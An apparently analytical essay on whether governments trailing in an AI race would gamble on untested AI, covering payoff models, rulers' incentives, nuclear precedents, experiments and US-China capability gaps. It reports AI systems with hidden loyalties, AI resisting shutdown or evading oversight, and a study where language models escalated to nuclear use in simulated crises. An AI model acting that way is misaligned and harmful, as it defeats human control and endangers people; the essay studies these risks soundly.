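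Much of the case for racing rests on the claim that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. Root's model starts from such a dilemma. Katzke and Futerman think the race is instead a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than an 11% chance that its rival will do the same.

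The low figure comes from the large reward that Katzke and Futerman chose, as an illustration, for mutual restraint. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, makes a more modest claim. She agrees that AI developers are moving fast and say they are racing, but she denies that speed is clearly good for them, "even selfishly".

Whether states face a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma depends on how dangerous the AI is. Suppose the rival has stopped, and a state that continued would either cause a catastrophe, with probability d, or win. If victory scores 0 and catastrophe scores 1, mutual restraint has some score m in between. Continuing has an expected score of d and stopping has a score of m. Lower scores are better, so the state should stop if d is greater than m. If catastrophe would be nine times as bad as victory would be good, compared with mutual restraint, m is 0.1, and a catastrophe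 chance above 10% turns the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. If catastrophe would be 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%.

This comparison leaves out the harm of defeat because a state whose rival has stopped is not about to be defeated. A trailing state might still set m higher than the leader would, since stopping would leave it permanently behind.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is in no state's interest, not even the likely winner's. They start with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, then lower the payoff for mutual racing because of its dangers and the payoff for racing alone because it may not bring a decisive advantage. In the adjusted version, each state gets 3 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

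They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with these numbers, racing is still never worse than restraint. Both give the same payoff if the rival holds back, but if the rival races, racing gives 1 and restraint gives 0, so a state with any doubt that its rival will hold back would race.

Their case therefore also depends on the claim that a state's choice affects what its rival does. Suppose the rival holds back 60% of the time if the state does, but only 20% of the time if the state races. Holding back is then worth 1.8 on average and racing is worth 1.4. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think states do have this influence, because a state that races convinces its rival to race too.

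Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race, and they consider that certainty unrealistic. It is much more realistic for a state on the verge of losing, since its rival has been racing and has nearly finished. The original objection could still apply. They mention in a footnote that extinction may be substantially worse than a rival's victory, but they leave this out of their payoffs. If including it made mutual racing worse than losing, a state should hold back even if its rival were certain to race.

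A trailing state may also still influence how carefully the leader finishes. Suppose the leader would run a 5% risk of catastrophe if nobody challenged it, but a 20% risk if the trailing state's gamble made it hurry. With e at 0.3, the trailing state's expected loss would be 0.335 if it accepted defeat. If it took a gamble with a 10% chance of winning, its expected loss would be 0.396, even if its own system were perfectly safe.

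## Would a leader accept more AI risk than the nation should?

A ruler who expects defeat to end in prison or execution may accept a far higher risk of AI catastrophe than the country should. If an unvetted system has a 10% chance of winning the race and defeat would be 30% as bad for the nation as catastrophe, the nation should tolerate at most a 4.3% chance of catastrophe. For the ruler, defeat might be 90% as bad as catastrophe, which would raise his limit to 90%.

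The ruler's and the nation's interests conflict sharply at risks well below that limit. If the system has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, the ruler would still deploy it because doing so lowers his expected loss slightly, from 0.90 to 0.86, even though it more than doubles the nation's, from 0.30 to 0.62.

This ruler cares about nobody but himself. A real one may have children, love his country or want future generations to admire him. Those attachments matter more here than in war, because a defeated ruler's family can often flee abroad and his reputation may recover, whereas human extinction would end both. We can include them by letting the ruler give some weight to the nation's cost of defeat and the rest to his own:

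| Weight on the nation's interest | Ruler's overall cost of defeat (e) | Tolerable risk (d*) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 90% |
| 10% | 0.84 | 53% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 30% |
| 50% | 0.60 | 15% |
| 100% | 0.30 | 4.3% |

Giving the nation's interest even a tenth of the weight sharply lowers the maximum risk a ruler would accept, but a ruler who weighs it equally with his own would still accept more than three times the risk that the nation should. Old age may make this worse, since a ruler of 80 has few years of his own to lose and only his attachments to deter him.

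A ruler also needs people to carry out the gamble, and they may refuse, as the German sailors did in 1918. Technical staff can refuse too. In Good Authority's *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* (2016), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer describes how Egyptians working in Libya's nuclear programme effectively went on strike for better conditions when Egypt and Libya clashed in 1977. AI could weaken this check. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that even dictators now rely on other people to stay in power, and warns that an AI workforce could be loyal only to its leaders. If AI systems also did most of the research, few engineers would be left to object to deploying the next system.

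### Would losing an AI race cost a leader office?

The ruler's cost of defeat is 0.9 only if losing the race would certainly ruin him. If defeat has only a 10% chance of ruining him, his cost of defeat is 0.09 and his limit is 1%, so a purely selfish ruler would be more cautious than the nation. With these numbers, defeat must have more than a one-in-three chance of ruining him before he would take more risk than the nation should.

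Nobody knows whether a leader losing an AI race would accept more risk than the nation should, because no leader has yet lost one. Military defeat is a poor guide because everyone knows when an army surrendered and who was in charge, whereas a lag in AI grows slowly. Rendall and colleagues also note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles and that assessments of its abilities are often wrong.

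The public finds it hard to judge which country is ahead in AI. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 36% of Americans thought China was more advanced and 12% thought the United States was, while 18% considered them equal and 33% were not sure. Yet the following month, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group described Chinese models in DigiChina's *Forum* as still closing the gap with American ones. So Americans who thought one country was ahead chose the wrong one by three to one. A public this poorly informed might never notice that its country had fallen behind, or might punish a leader for a lag that didn't exist.

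Something similar happened after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 partly on a "missile gap" that the Eisenhower administration had supposedly allowed to open. He narrowly beat Eisenhower's vice-president, Richard Nixon, and within a year American intelligence had established that the gap favoured the United States. Eisenhower retired to his farm, and his party lost at most an election because of the supposed gap. The gap may not have decided even that, since the economy was also in recession in 1960.

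A leader can also say that the race was about something else. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, argues that building artificial general intelligence (AGI) would not automatically make a state dominant, because it would still have to turn AGI into wealth and military power. A government without the best model could point to its robots, its factories or the popularity of its free models abroad. A leader who never promised to win can make this case more easily. Croco found that people punish leaders for losing wars when those leaders are responsible for them, and a leader who declares an AI race takes on a similar responsibility. Rendall and colleagues record that President Trump has declared such a race, writing "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisting that the United States is ahead.

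### When a lag becomes a defeat

If a rival announced a breakthrough, a trailing government could dispute that the rival had reached AGI, or promise to match it within months. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI presented abilities so dramatic that its own leaders and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia spoke openly of AGI having arrived. But definitions of AGI differ. OpenAI's requires a system to outperform humans, while CNAS's requires only human-level performance across a wide variety of tasks. CNAS also warns that AGI may emerge gradually and that outsiders may be unable to observe it.

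A ruler might learn from spies, before the public knew, that a rival state was on the verge of superintelligence. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* describes this situation as a national security emergency for that state's rivals. The ruler would fear subjugation but would not yet face an angry public. He could keep either a gamble or inaction secret, so domestic punishment would depend on what people found out later.

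An ultimatum is harder to hide because it sets a deadline and demands something. Whether the ruler's interests diverge from the nation's depends on the demand. Giving up trade concessions or disputed territory does the country considerable harm but may leave the ruler in office. If he must step down or stand trial, he may be ruined even though the country suffers little. Lloyd George made this second kind of demand in 1916 when he called for the removal of the "Prussian military caste", and Germany's leaders responded by gambling.

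The most plausible trigger is a conventional war that the trailing state is losing. The AI competition could help start one. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a simulation in which the team playing the United States blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the most advanced chip factories are. That judgement was made for a game and is weak evidence of the real probabilities. But if a war went badly, the ruler would face a visible defeat on a clear date, the kind that has ended other leaders' careers, and using unvetted AI would be one of the long shots available to him. Goemans and Fey list introducing a new weapon among the ways leaders can deliberately add risk to a war.

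In that case the ruler would be gambling because of the war, and could do so even if his country had never trailed in AI. The system might also be much less advanced than a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues mention the worry that weaker states that are losing ground might let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. One precedent is the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system, which partly automated retaliation.

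### Elected leaders, ruling parties and personal dictators

An elected leader usually has the least to fear from defeat. Ex-presidents keep their freedom and their pensions, so suppose that losing an election is a fifth as bad for a leader as a catastrophe. Even if defeat in the AI race made losing the election certain, the leader's personal limit would be 2.5%, below the nation's 4.3%.

American voters also give their leaders little reason to take the risk. In a December 2025 poll reported in *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025), eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach to AI, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found in April 2026 that most voters would choose stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead as a result.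 But Pew Research Center found that 43% of Americans consider American leadership in AI extremely or very important. All three surveys asked about a possible future, and people who accept the risk of losing a lead may react differently to an ultimatum.

Elected politicians also listen to people other than voters. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes fear of falling behind as a powerful political argument against regulating AI. At a Senate hearing in 2023, for example, the technology industry's main trade group warned that too much regulation would give "authoritarian nations" an advantage. That pressure can weaken vetting even in a democracy whose leaders face no personal danger.

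In a party-based autocracy, a few hundred insiders matter more than the public. They are better placed to notice that the country is falling behind, and they can remove a leader they blame for it. A dictator who loses the support of strong elites risks a coup, as a commentary in Fortune (2026) explains in discussing economic reform. But these insiders would also suffer in an AI catastrophe, and they can punish a leader for recklessness as well as for failure. Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964 after accusing him of impulsive schemes, and many historians count the Cuban missile crisis among their grievances. Strong elites may therefore make a leader more afraid of losing the race while also limiting the risks he can take to win it.

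Personal dictators have fewer such restraints. Way and Weeks (2012), in *Making it Personal*, studied which regimes tried to build nuclear weapons between 1946 and 2009. They classed a regime as personalist if one leader dominated the state, using signs such as whether he controlled the security forces himself and whether the ruling committee merely approved his decisions. They then counted the share of years in which each kind of regime was pursuing the bomb, using two different lists of nuclear programmes:

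| List of programmes | Personalist regimes | All other regimes |
|---|---|---|
| Jo and Gartzke | 5.4% of years | 2.7% of years |
| Singh and Way | 7% of years | 2.1% of years |

Way and Weeks argue that these rulers wanted to protect themselves as well as their countries. A competent army could overthrow the dictator who built it. Saddam Hussein feared a coup so much that he limited communication even between his senior officers. A nuclear programme gives military power to scientists, who are much less likely to stage a coup, and it deters foreign governments from removing the ruler. The Wilson Center notes that two dictators who ended their nuclear programmes, Saddam and Muammar Gaddafi, later lost power and their lives.

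AI could offer such a ruler even more. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that a regime could secure permanent loyalty much more easily from AI supporters than from human ones. It could save a copy of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. If victory brings a ruler a personal prize worth g on top of what the nation gains, his tolerable risk becomes

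$$d^* = \frac{p\,(e+g)}{1-e}$$

With a 10% chance of winning, e at 0.3 and g at 0.5, the limit is 11.4% instead of 4.3%. A ruler with no fear of defeat (e = 0) would still accept a 5% risk. That ruler would be acting from ambition rather than gambling for resurrection, and a ruler who was ahead could be tempted just as easily.

The nuclear evidence shows only that personal rulers are drawn to weapons that protect them. They risked sanctions or an air strike by trying to build a bomb, but a shared AI catastrophe would leave them nothing to protect. According to Braut-Hegghammer in Good Authority, neither Saddam nor Gaddafi made the bomb his main priority, even after foreign air strikes, and personalist dictators are less likely than others to succeed in building one. A similarly mismanaged AI programme would lower the chance of winning the race and might raise the chance of catastrophe.

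Regime labels are a rough guide. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems that support authoritarian practices in different political systems, and finds that weaknesses such as gaps in oversight and excessive reliance on automation do not follow regime type. A country can also change category without changing its constitution much. Way and Weeks classify Mao Zedong's China as personalist but not Jiang Zemin's, although the same party ruled throughout.

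### Autocrats have their own reasons to fear uncontrolled AI

An AI system that escapes control may threaten a dictator before it threatens anyone else, because he has the most power to lose. The physicist Max Tegmark made this argument to CNBC (2024), saying that China's government would have a reason not to build AGI even if the United States did not exist, "because they want to be in control". Tegmark also repeated a story he had heard from Elon Musk. In that story, Musk warned Chinese officials in early 2023 that a superintelligence would rule China in place of the Communist Party, and China issued its first AI regulations within a month. The story is weak evidence that the warning had any effect, since it is second-hand and China already had rules for recommendation algorithms in 2022.

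The general argument is stronger than the anecdote. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure. Dictators control people through fear and devotion, but a machine does not fear punishment, and any loyalty it shows may be simulated. AI may also put many citizens out of work, which is dangerous for a regime that justifies its rule by delivering growth. An AI system could also be loyal to someone other than the leader. Forethought warns of hidden loyalties that are difficult to detect, and names the heads of AI projects and military officials among the people most likely to attempt a coup with AI.

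MacAskill and Moorhouse describe AI supporters that stay loyal permanently, while *Algorithmic A-Legality* describes unreliable machines. These could be the same systems, differing only in whether they were successfully vetted. A dictator who wants AI to protect him therefore has a selfish reason to test it thoroughly, whereas the thrift owner with nothing left to lose had no such reason to be careful.

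How much this restrains him depends on how safe he already is. For example, a system might have a 10% chance of winning, a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a further 5% chance of bringing down the ruler while leaving the country no worse off than an ordinary defeat would. Losing power this way counts as a loss of 0.9 for the ruler.

| | Expected loss from holding back | Expected loss from deploying |
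|---|---|---|
| Nation | 0.30 | 0.291 |
| Secure ruler (defeat costs him 0.3) | 0.30 | 0.321 |
| Desperate ruler (defeat costs him 0.9) | 0.90 | 0.813 |

The secure ruler refuses a gamble that would slightly benefit the nation, because he alone bears the extra danger, while the desperate ruler accepts it because he expects to lose power anyway. The fear of losing control is therefore a good reason to expect autocrats to be cautious in ordinary times, but it gives little protection in the kind of crisis where a leader would gamble for resurrection.

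What a ruler means by control also matters. In July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI must always remain under human control, according to China's State Council (2026). Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina that the speech contained his first known reference to "loss of control" over AI specifically. But she notes that "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, and it is unclear whether China's leaders share AI safety researchers' worry about systems pursuing the wrong goals.

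Other evidence suggests that politics is the older concern. Political Wire's *China Is Worried AI Threatens Party Rule* (2025) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Beijing fears chatbots could lead people to question the Party. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) found some concern in Chinese documents about AI copying itself or evading human oversight, but much less than in American ones. Chinese rules had always addressed algorithms that could mobilise the public.

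Testing an AI system for forbidden opinions does little to protect against a catastrophe, because a system could refuse every politically sensitive question and still resist being switched off. The wish for control can also encourage development. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues that the Party is pursuing AGI partly to bind it to Party-state governance. A ruler who thinks AGI is coming anyway may also feel safer owning it than living under a foreign one.

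Lu suggests that a state's attention to safety also depends on its position in the race. She writes that Chinese decision-makers treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant, low priority when Chinese models lagged well behind, and became more interested as the models approached the frontier. A leader whose state falls behind suddenly may therefore have to make decisions about dangers that his officials have hardly studied.

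### Who tells the leader how dangerous the system is?

Leaders rely on companies, laboratories and officials to test AI systems and report on them, and these groups may have their own reasons for wanting the systems deployed. In a preliminary paper, *War as an Internal Information Problem*, Davis (2021) models the same problem in war. An intelligence agency knows whether its country's forces are strong, middling or hopeless, and it wants war more than the leader does. It reports honestly when the forces are hopeless, because it does not want a war that is sure to fail, but it describes middling forces as strong. The leader knows about this bias but still cannot tell middling forces from strong ones, so he sometimes makes demands that lead to a war he would have avoided with better information.

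The same argument applies to vetting. Suppose a leader will accept a catastrophe chance of up to 4.3%, while the laboratory, which wants the prestige and funding, will accept 20%. The true danger is 1% with probability 60%, 10% with probability 20%, and 60% with probability 20%. The laboratory admits to the 60% danger because it would suffer too, but it calls the other two acceptable. When the leader hears "acceptable", the average danger is 3.25%, so he deploys. In one out of four such cases, the real danger is 10%, more than twice his limit.

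Distrusting the reports doesn't solve the problem. If dangers of 1% and 10% were equally likely and officials called both "acceptable", the leader would estimate the danger at 5.5% and reject even a system that was safe enough. Officials who expected to be blamed for a disaster might instead exaggerate the danger.

Independent checks would help, but they are weakest where one person holds the most power. The managers of Iraq's nuclear programme hid major failures and delays from Saddam. Braut-Hegghammer writes that Saddam realised they were not telling him everything but had no institution that could audit them, partly because he had broken up the state to protect himself. Neither he nor Gaddafi had a realistic idea of how long it would take to build a bomb. A dictator whose AI programme was run this way could misjudge both the chance of winning and the chance of catastrophe.

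Companies in democracies can mislead a leader in a different way, by exaggerating the threat from abroad. Rendall and colleagues observe that much of the lobbying about a race with China comes from the technology industry. They compare it with earlier cases in which groups with inside information and an interest in competition inflated foreign threats. With a 10% chance of winning, persuading a leader that defeat would mean a loss of 0.5 instead of 0.3 raises the risk of catastrophe the leader would accept from 4.3% to 10%. The leader would then go ahead with the deployment even after an accurate warning of an 8% risk.

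But some people in the industry warn openly of the danger. Axios reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, publicly put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. An elected leader can read such a warning in the news and ask the company to explain it, while a dictator whose engineers are afraid to bring him bad news may never hear one.

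## Do people who fall behind take more risk in experiments?

People who are behind take more risk in some contests, mainly when they are still close enough to catch up. But in a recent experiment built around an AI race, the effect is weak and depends on how the researchers analyse the data. Simulated crises suggest that facing a deadline may matter more than being behind.

### An AI race for £2

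In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han matched people online in pairs to play companies developing a technology. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and immediately paid 1.4 units more than Safe. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

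Choosing Unsafe created a risk that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback at the end of the race and lose everything they had earned in it. Losers never suffered a setback. For a player who had always chosen Unsafe, the chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game, and it was proportionally lower for players who had chosen Unsafe less often.

These rules make Unsafe very tempting. In a race of nine rounds, which is the average length, a player's expected earnings in units are:

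| What happens | 10% version | 60% version | 90% version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players always choose Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| The player chooses Unsafe once, the rival never does | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Both players always choose Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| The player chooses Safe once, the rival never does | 17 | 17 | 17 |

A single Unsafe choice beats a rival who always plays safe, and even in the riskiest version it raises average earnings by two-thirds. But if both players keep choosing Unsafe in that version, each earns almost nothing on average, and either would earn more by losing narrowly.

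Losing was also nearly as bad as a setback. A loser typically kept about 10 units, while a winner got about 110 and a player who suffered a setback got nothing. The cost of defeat, e, was therefore about 0.9, so the players were close to a payoff floor from the start.

The analysis covered 338 people, who chose Unsafe 58% of the time from the second round on. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions, that people would play more safely in the 90% version than in the 60% version and that a person's general taste for risk would be related to their choices. Neither prediction held. People chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both versions, and 64% of the time in the 10% version, which the researchers added after seeing the first results.

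The finding about falling behind comes from an exploratory analysis, which the researchers had not committed to in advance. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their chance of choosing Unsafe next (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). A player with an even chance of choosing Unsafe in a level race would have a 43% chance when one step ahead and a 57% chance when one step behind. When the analysis left out each player's first-round choice, the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.113).

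The effect also depends on what happened in the previous round. With the same coefficients and the same even chance in a level race, a player who is one step behind has these chances of choosing Unsafe:

| Previous round | Chance of choosing Unsafe |
|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | 57% |
| The player chose Safe, the rival chose Unsafe | 52% |
| The player chose Unsafe, the rival chose Safe | 46% |
| Both chose Unsafe | 45% |

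Players who had just chosen Unsafe were, if anything, less likely to repeat it when they were behind. The top row is also not the usual situation, since both players chose Safe in fewer than half of the rounds. When the researchers estimated a single effect of position across all four situations, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, but the difference was not statistically significant. The paper's title makes a much stronger claim than these results support.

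All players started this race level, and the only way to get ahead was to choose Unsafe more often than the rival. The players in front therefore tended to be those who favoured Unsafe anyway, which could hide a real effect of falling behind. For the same reason, winners necessarily chose Unsafe more often than losers. A cleaner experiment would give one player a head start at random.

Players who were behind also had a simpler reason to choose Unsafe. It carried no risk for someone with no hope of winning, because they could not suffer a setback, and it still paid an extra 1.4 units a round, or about 3p.

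The rival's last move predicted a player's choice better than race position did. If a player had just chosen Safe in a level race and the rival had chosen Unsafe, a 50% chance that the player would choose Unsafe next rose to about 65% (p = 0.002). But in a separate analysis that allowed for lasting differences between pairs, the rival's last move and the player's position both narrowly missed statistical significance. The experiment therefore gives somewhat more support to the idea that people match a reckless rival, which a leading state could also do, than to the idea that they gamble because they are losing.

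The results also don't settle whether the psychological explanation is correct. Fernández Domingos and Han measured each person's taste for risk before the race, using coin-toss gambles that could only bring gains, so the test did not measure how people respond to losses, which matter in prospect theory.

The biggest difference from an AI catastrophe is that a setback in the experiment affected only the player who suffered it. A player who lost to a reckless rival kept their own earnings whatever happened to the winner, whereas a country that lost an AI race could still suffer from the winner's mistakes. The experiment shows how people weigh a small prize against a risk to themselves. They might be more careful if an Unsafe choice could also wipe out the other player's money, or less careful if the rival's Unsafe choice could wipe out their own.

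### Just behind the leaders

Weightlifting provides stronger evidence because athletes announce how much they will try to lift before each attempt, so researchers can observe the risk separately from the result. *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) covers 3,763 athletes who competed at the Olympics and at world and European championships between 1990 and 2006. Each athlete gets three attempts at each of two kinds of lift and can see the rankings between attempts. A heavier weight brings a better score if the lift succeeds but makes failure more likely.

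Genakos and Pagliero compared each athlete's choices at different moments of the same competition. Athletes took more risk the further they fell from first place to sixth, where they announced a weight at least 1.8 kg heavier than they would have in first. That is about half the average increase from one attempt to the next. Below sixth place they became more cautious, and from eighteenth place down they took no more risk than the leaders.

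This fits the prediction of Stafford, Trager and Dafoe that the most dangerous laggard is one that can still compete. It also suggests that the athletes weighed what they could gain. Risk-taking differed most between first and second place and between third and fourth. An athlete in second is one place away from gold, and one in fourth is one place away from a medal. If the athletes had simply hated losing, those near the bottom would probably not have been as careful as those in first place.

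A race between two states has no sixth place, but the distance to the competitor in front may affect risk-taking as rank does in weightlifting. Genakos and Pagliero found no important difference in their results when they accounted for how close the nearest competitors were. A more serious problem with the comparison is that a weightlifter who fails a lift loses only that attempt. The athlete keeps the best weight lifted so far, and the failure does not harm the other competitors' chances.

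Genakos and Pagliero cite studies which found that mutual funds with poor midyear results made their returns more volatile, and that losing football teams were more likely to make risky substitutions.

Whether such a gamble can work depends partly on how the leader responds. In *Risk-taking tournaments*, Nieken and Sliwka (2010) modelled a contest in which two people each choose a safe or a risky strategy, and then ran it as an experiment. In their model, the best choice depends on the size of the lead and on whether the two risky strategies tend to succeed and fail together. Participants mostly behaved as the model predicted.

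For example, suppose the leader is 10 points ahead, and the risky strategy adds or subtracts 20 points with even odds. These are the trailing player's chances of winning after choosing the risky strategy:

| Leader's choice | Trailing player's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Safe | 50% |
| Risky, with separate luck | 25% |
| Risky, with the same luck | 0% |

In the last row, both scores rise or fall together, so the leader stays 10 points ahead. Something similar could happen in AI if two states use such similar methods that the same shortcut would work for both or fail for both. The leading state could then protect its position by copying the trailing state's shortcut. The trailing state would gain nothing, and both states would run the risk.

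Competitors who fall behind do not always take more risk. *Leading effect risk taking and sabotage in two stage tournaments* examined professional teams in a two-stage competition where one side began with an advantage. The results did not support the theoretical prediction that teams lagging behind would gamble in the final stage because they had "nothing to lose".

### Experts playing out an AI race

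Unlike athletes and online volunteers, players of *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about the future of AI, have to think about wars and foreign governments. Teams represent the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Alphabet and Tencent, and compete to develop AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what three people who ran the game saw in 43 sessions between 2020 and 2024.

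No team, whether ahead or behind, ever delayed deploying its most advanced system because of safety concerns, although the organisers explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. This recklessness therefore had little to do with being behind. Ignorance is also a poor explanation, since at least 39 of the sessions included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to.

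In "quite a few" games, the side losing the race attacked the leader to stop it from finishing, for instance by hacking its research. Gruetzemacher and colleagues became more worried about such attacks as they ran more games. They think a trailing state would feel justified because, without an agreement protecting its independence, it could see the leader's new system as a threat to its existence. Such an attack is also a gamble for resurrection, but the immediate danger is war rather than an untested AI system.

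Players portrayed the Chinese government as at least as serious about safety as the American one, and the companies as less responsible than either government. However, most of the players came from Europe and the United States, so this shows what they thought Chinese leaders would do. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that even American players struggled to switch between playing presidents of different parties.

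The evidence is also impressionistic. The people who ran the sessions also helped design the game and wrote the paper, and they filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. They give no count of how often runners-up attacked. The format may also encourage recklessness, because a team that holds back on the final turn has no later turn in which to benefit, and players face no real consequences from a bad dice roll.

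### Language models facing defeat

A final turn also changed how one language model behaved in a simulated nuclear crisis. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose one of 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each option a number, with 450 for the first use of nuclear weapons and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but the models saw only descriptions of the options. In 12 games, the scenario set a deadline.

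GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in those games:

| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Games won against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Highest point reached on the ladder (median) | 175 | 900 |
| Share of games in which it used nuclear weapons | 17% | 100% |

Losing alone did not make GPT-5.2 gamble. In a 40-turn game without a deadline, it played both sides, and neither went beyond nuclear signalling even though one slowly lost territory throughout. But in a game due to end on turn 12, Claude interpreted GPT-5.2's early restraint as weakness and was close to total victory on turn 11. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won outright.

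This is the last-chance logic of Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model. If leaders behave as GPT-5.2 did, a trailing state would be most dangerous when it believed its rival was about to win the race, and years of earlier restraint would offer little reassurance.

But only one of the three models clearly showed this pattern. Claude typically climbed to about 850 with or without a deadline, and Gemini was erratic throughout. The games with deadlines also had different stories, including fear of a first strike and a threat to the regime's survival, so Payne accepts that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. A better test would run the same crisis many more times, with and without a deadline.

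The rules also rewarded escalation, because the side that acted more aggressively gained territory. A nuclear threat that might have led to disaster in a real crisis could therefore win the game.

GPT-5.2 twice ended up in all-out nuclear war without choosing it. The simulation included random accidents that replaced some chosen actions with more severe ones, and both times this happened to a choice that was already extreme. A state that skipped only some of its safety tests could also end up taking a much larger risk than it intended.

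Language models are doubtful stand-ins for human leaders. In Payne's games, no model ever chose any of the eight options that involved conceding or surrendering, though real leaders sometimes concede, as Khomeini did in 1988. At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, whereas no government has used them in war since 1945. Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that restrains people, but he adds that the historical record may be too short to show what people would do under enough pressure. He also cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

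None of the players in these studies, human or artificial, could lose an office, a fortune or their freedom, so the studies cannot test whether a leader would gamble with the country to save himself. These experiments are more useful for showing which features of a situation might matter, such as a small gap or a fixed end date, than for estimating how often a real leader would take the risk.

The models' behaviour may matter more directly if governments use them as advisers. Payne does not expect anyone to let language models make nuclear decisions, but he expects AI to play a growing part in assessing crises. A government might test a model in a slow-moving scenario and find it cautious, then consult it when a rival appeared to be days from victory. GPT-5.2's results suggest that the test would be a poor guide to the advice the model would then give.

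## Are states that trail in AI behaving this way now?

There is no public sign that any trailing government is gambling on unsafe AI. China is the closest challenger to the United States, and some of its companies release models with weak safeguards. But companies can be careless for many reasons, and nobody has shown that the Chinese state told them to take risks in order to catch up.

### How far behind is China?

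Since 2023, every AI model at the frontier has come from the United States, according to the research group Epoch AI. The best Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Estimates from 2026 fall within that range. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, finds the American model that a Chinese one matches and compares their release dates. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro with this method in April, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June. Dan Wang's essay *America and China*, published by Freedom Frequency on 12 November, compared the two countries' leading laboratories as groups.

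| Date | Comparison | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | About 8 months |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability | About 6 months |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking ability | About 4 months |
| November 2026 | Leading laboratories | 6 to 9 months |

Test scores are more confusing. On 9 October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. Two months later, *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, reported that no Chinese model was in the top ten of a ranking by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. On 8 December, the best Chinese model scored 47 and the American leader scored 65, a gap of 18 points, up from 4 in January.

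Part of the increase comes from a new version of the ranking, which gives more weight to unpublished questions and to long, complex tasks. But even on the new version, the gap grew from 12 points to 18 in just over a month.

Both reports can be right, because the gap depends on the test. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 trailed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by about one point on a school mathematics contest where both scored close to 100%, but by 36 points at rewriting software in another programming language. These comparisons cover only released models, and a laboratory in either country may be holding back a better one.

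China could overtake American laboratories by skipping tests only if those laboratories spent longer on vetting than their lead of six to nine months. They probably don't, since the Atlantic Council (2026), an American think tank, counted about 18 new frontier models from the leading laboratories in eight months, or roughly one every two weeks.

### Computing power and the other trailing states

China is even further behind in computing power. Wang estimates that the United States has roughly seven times as much. In testimony that Brookings published in April 2026, Kyle Chan noted that Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to invest just over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

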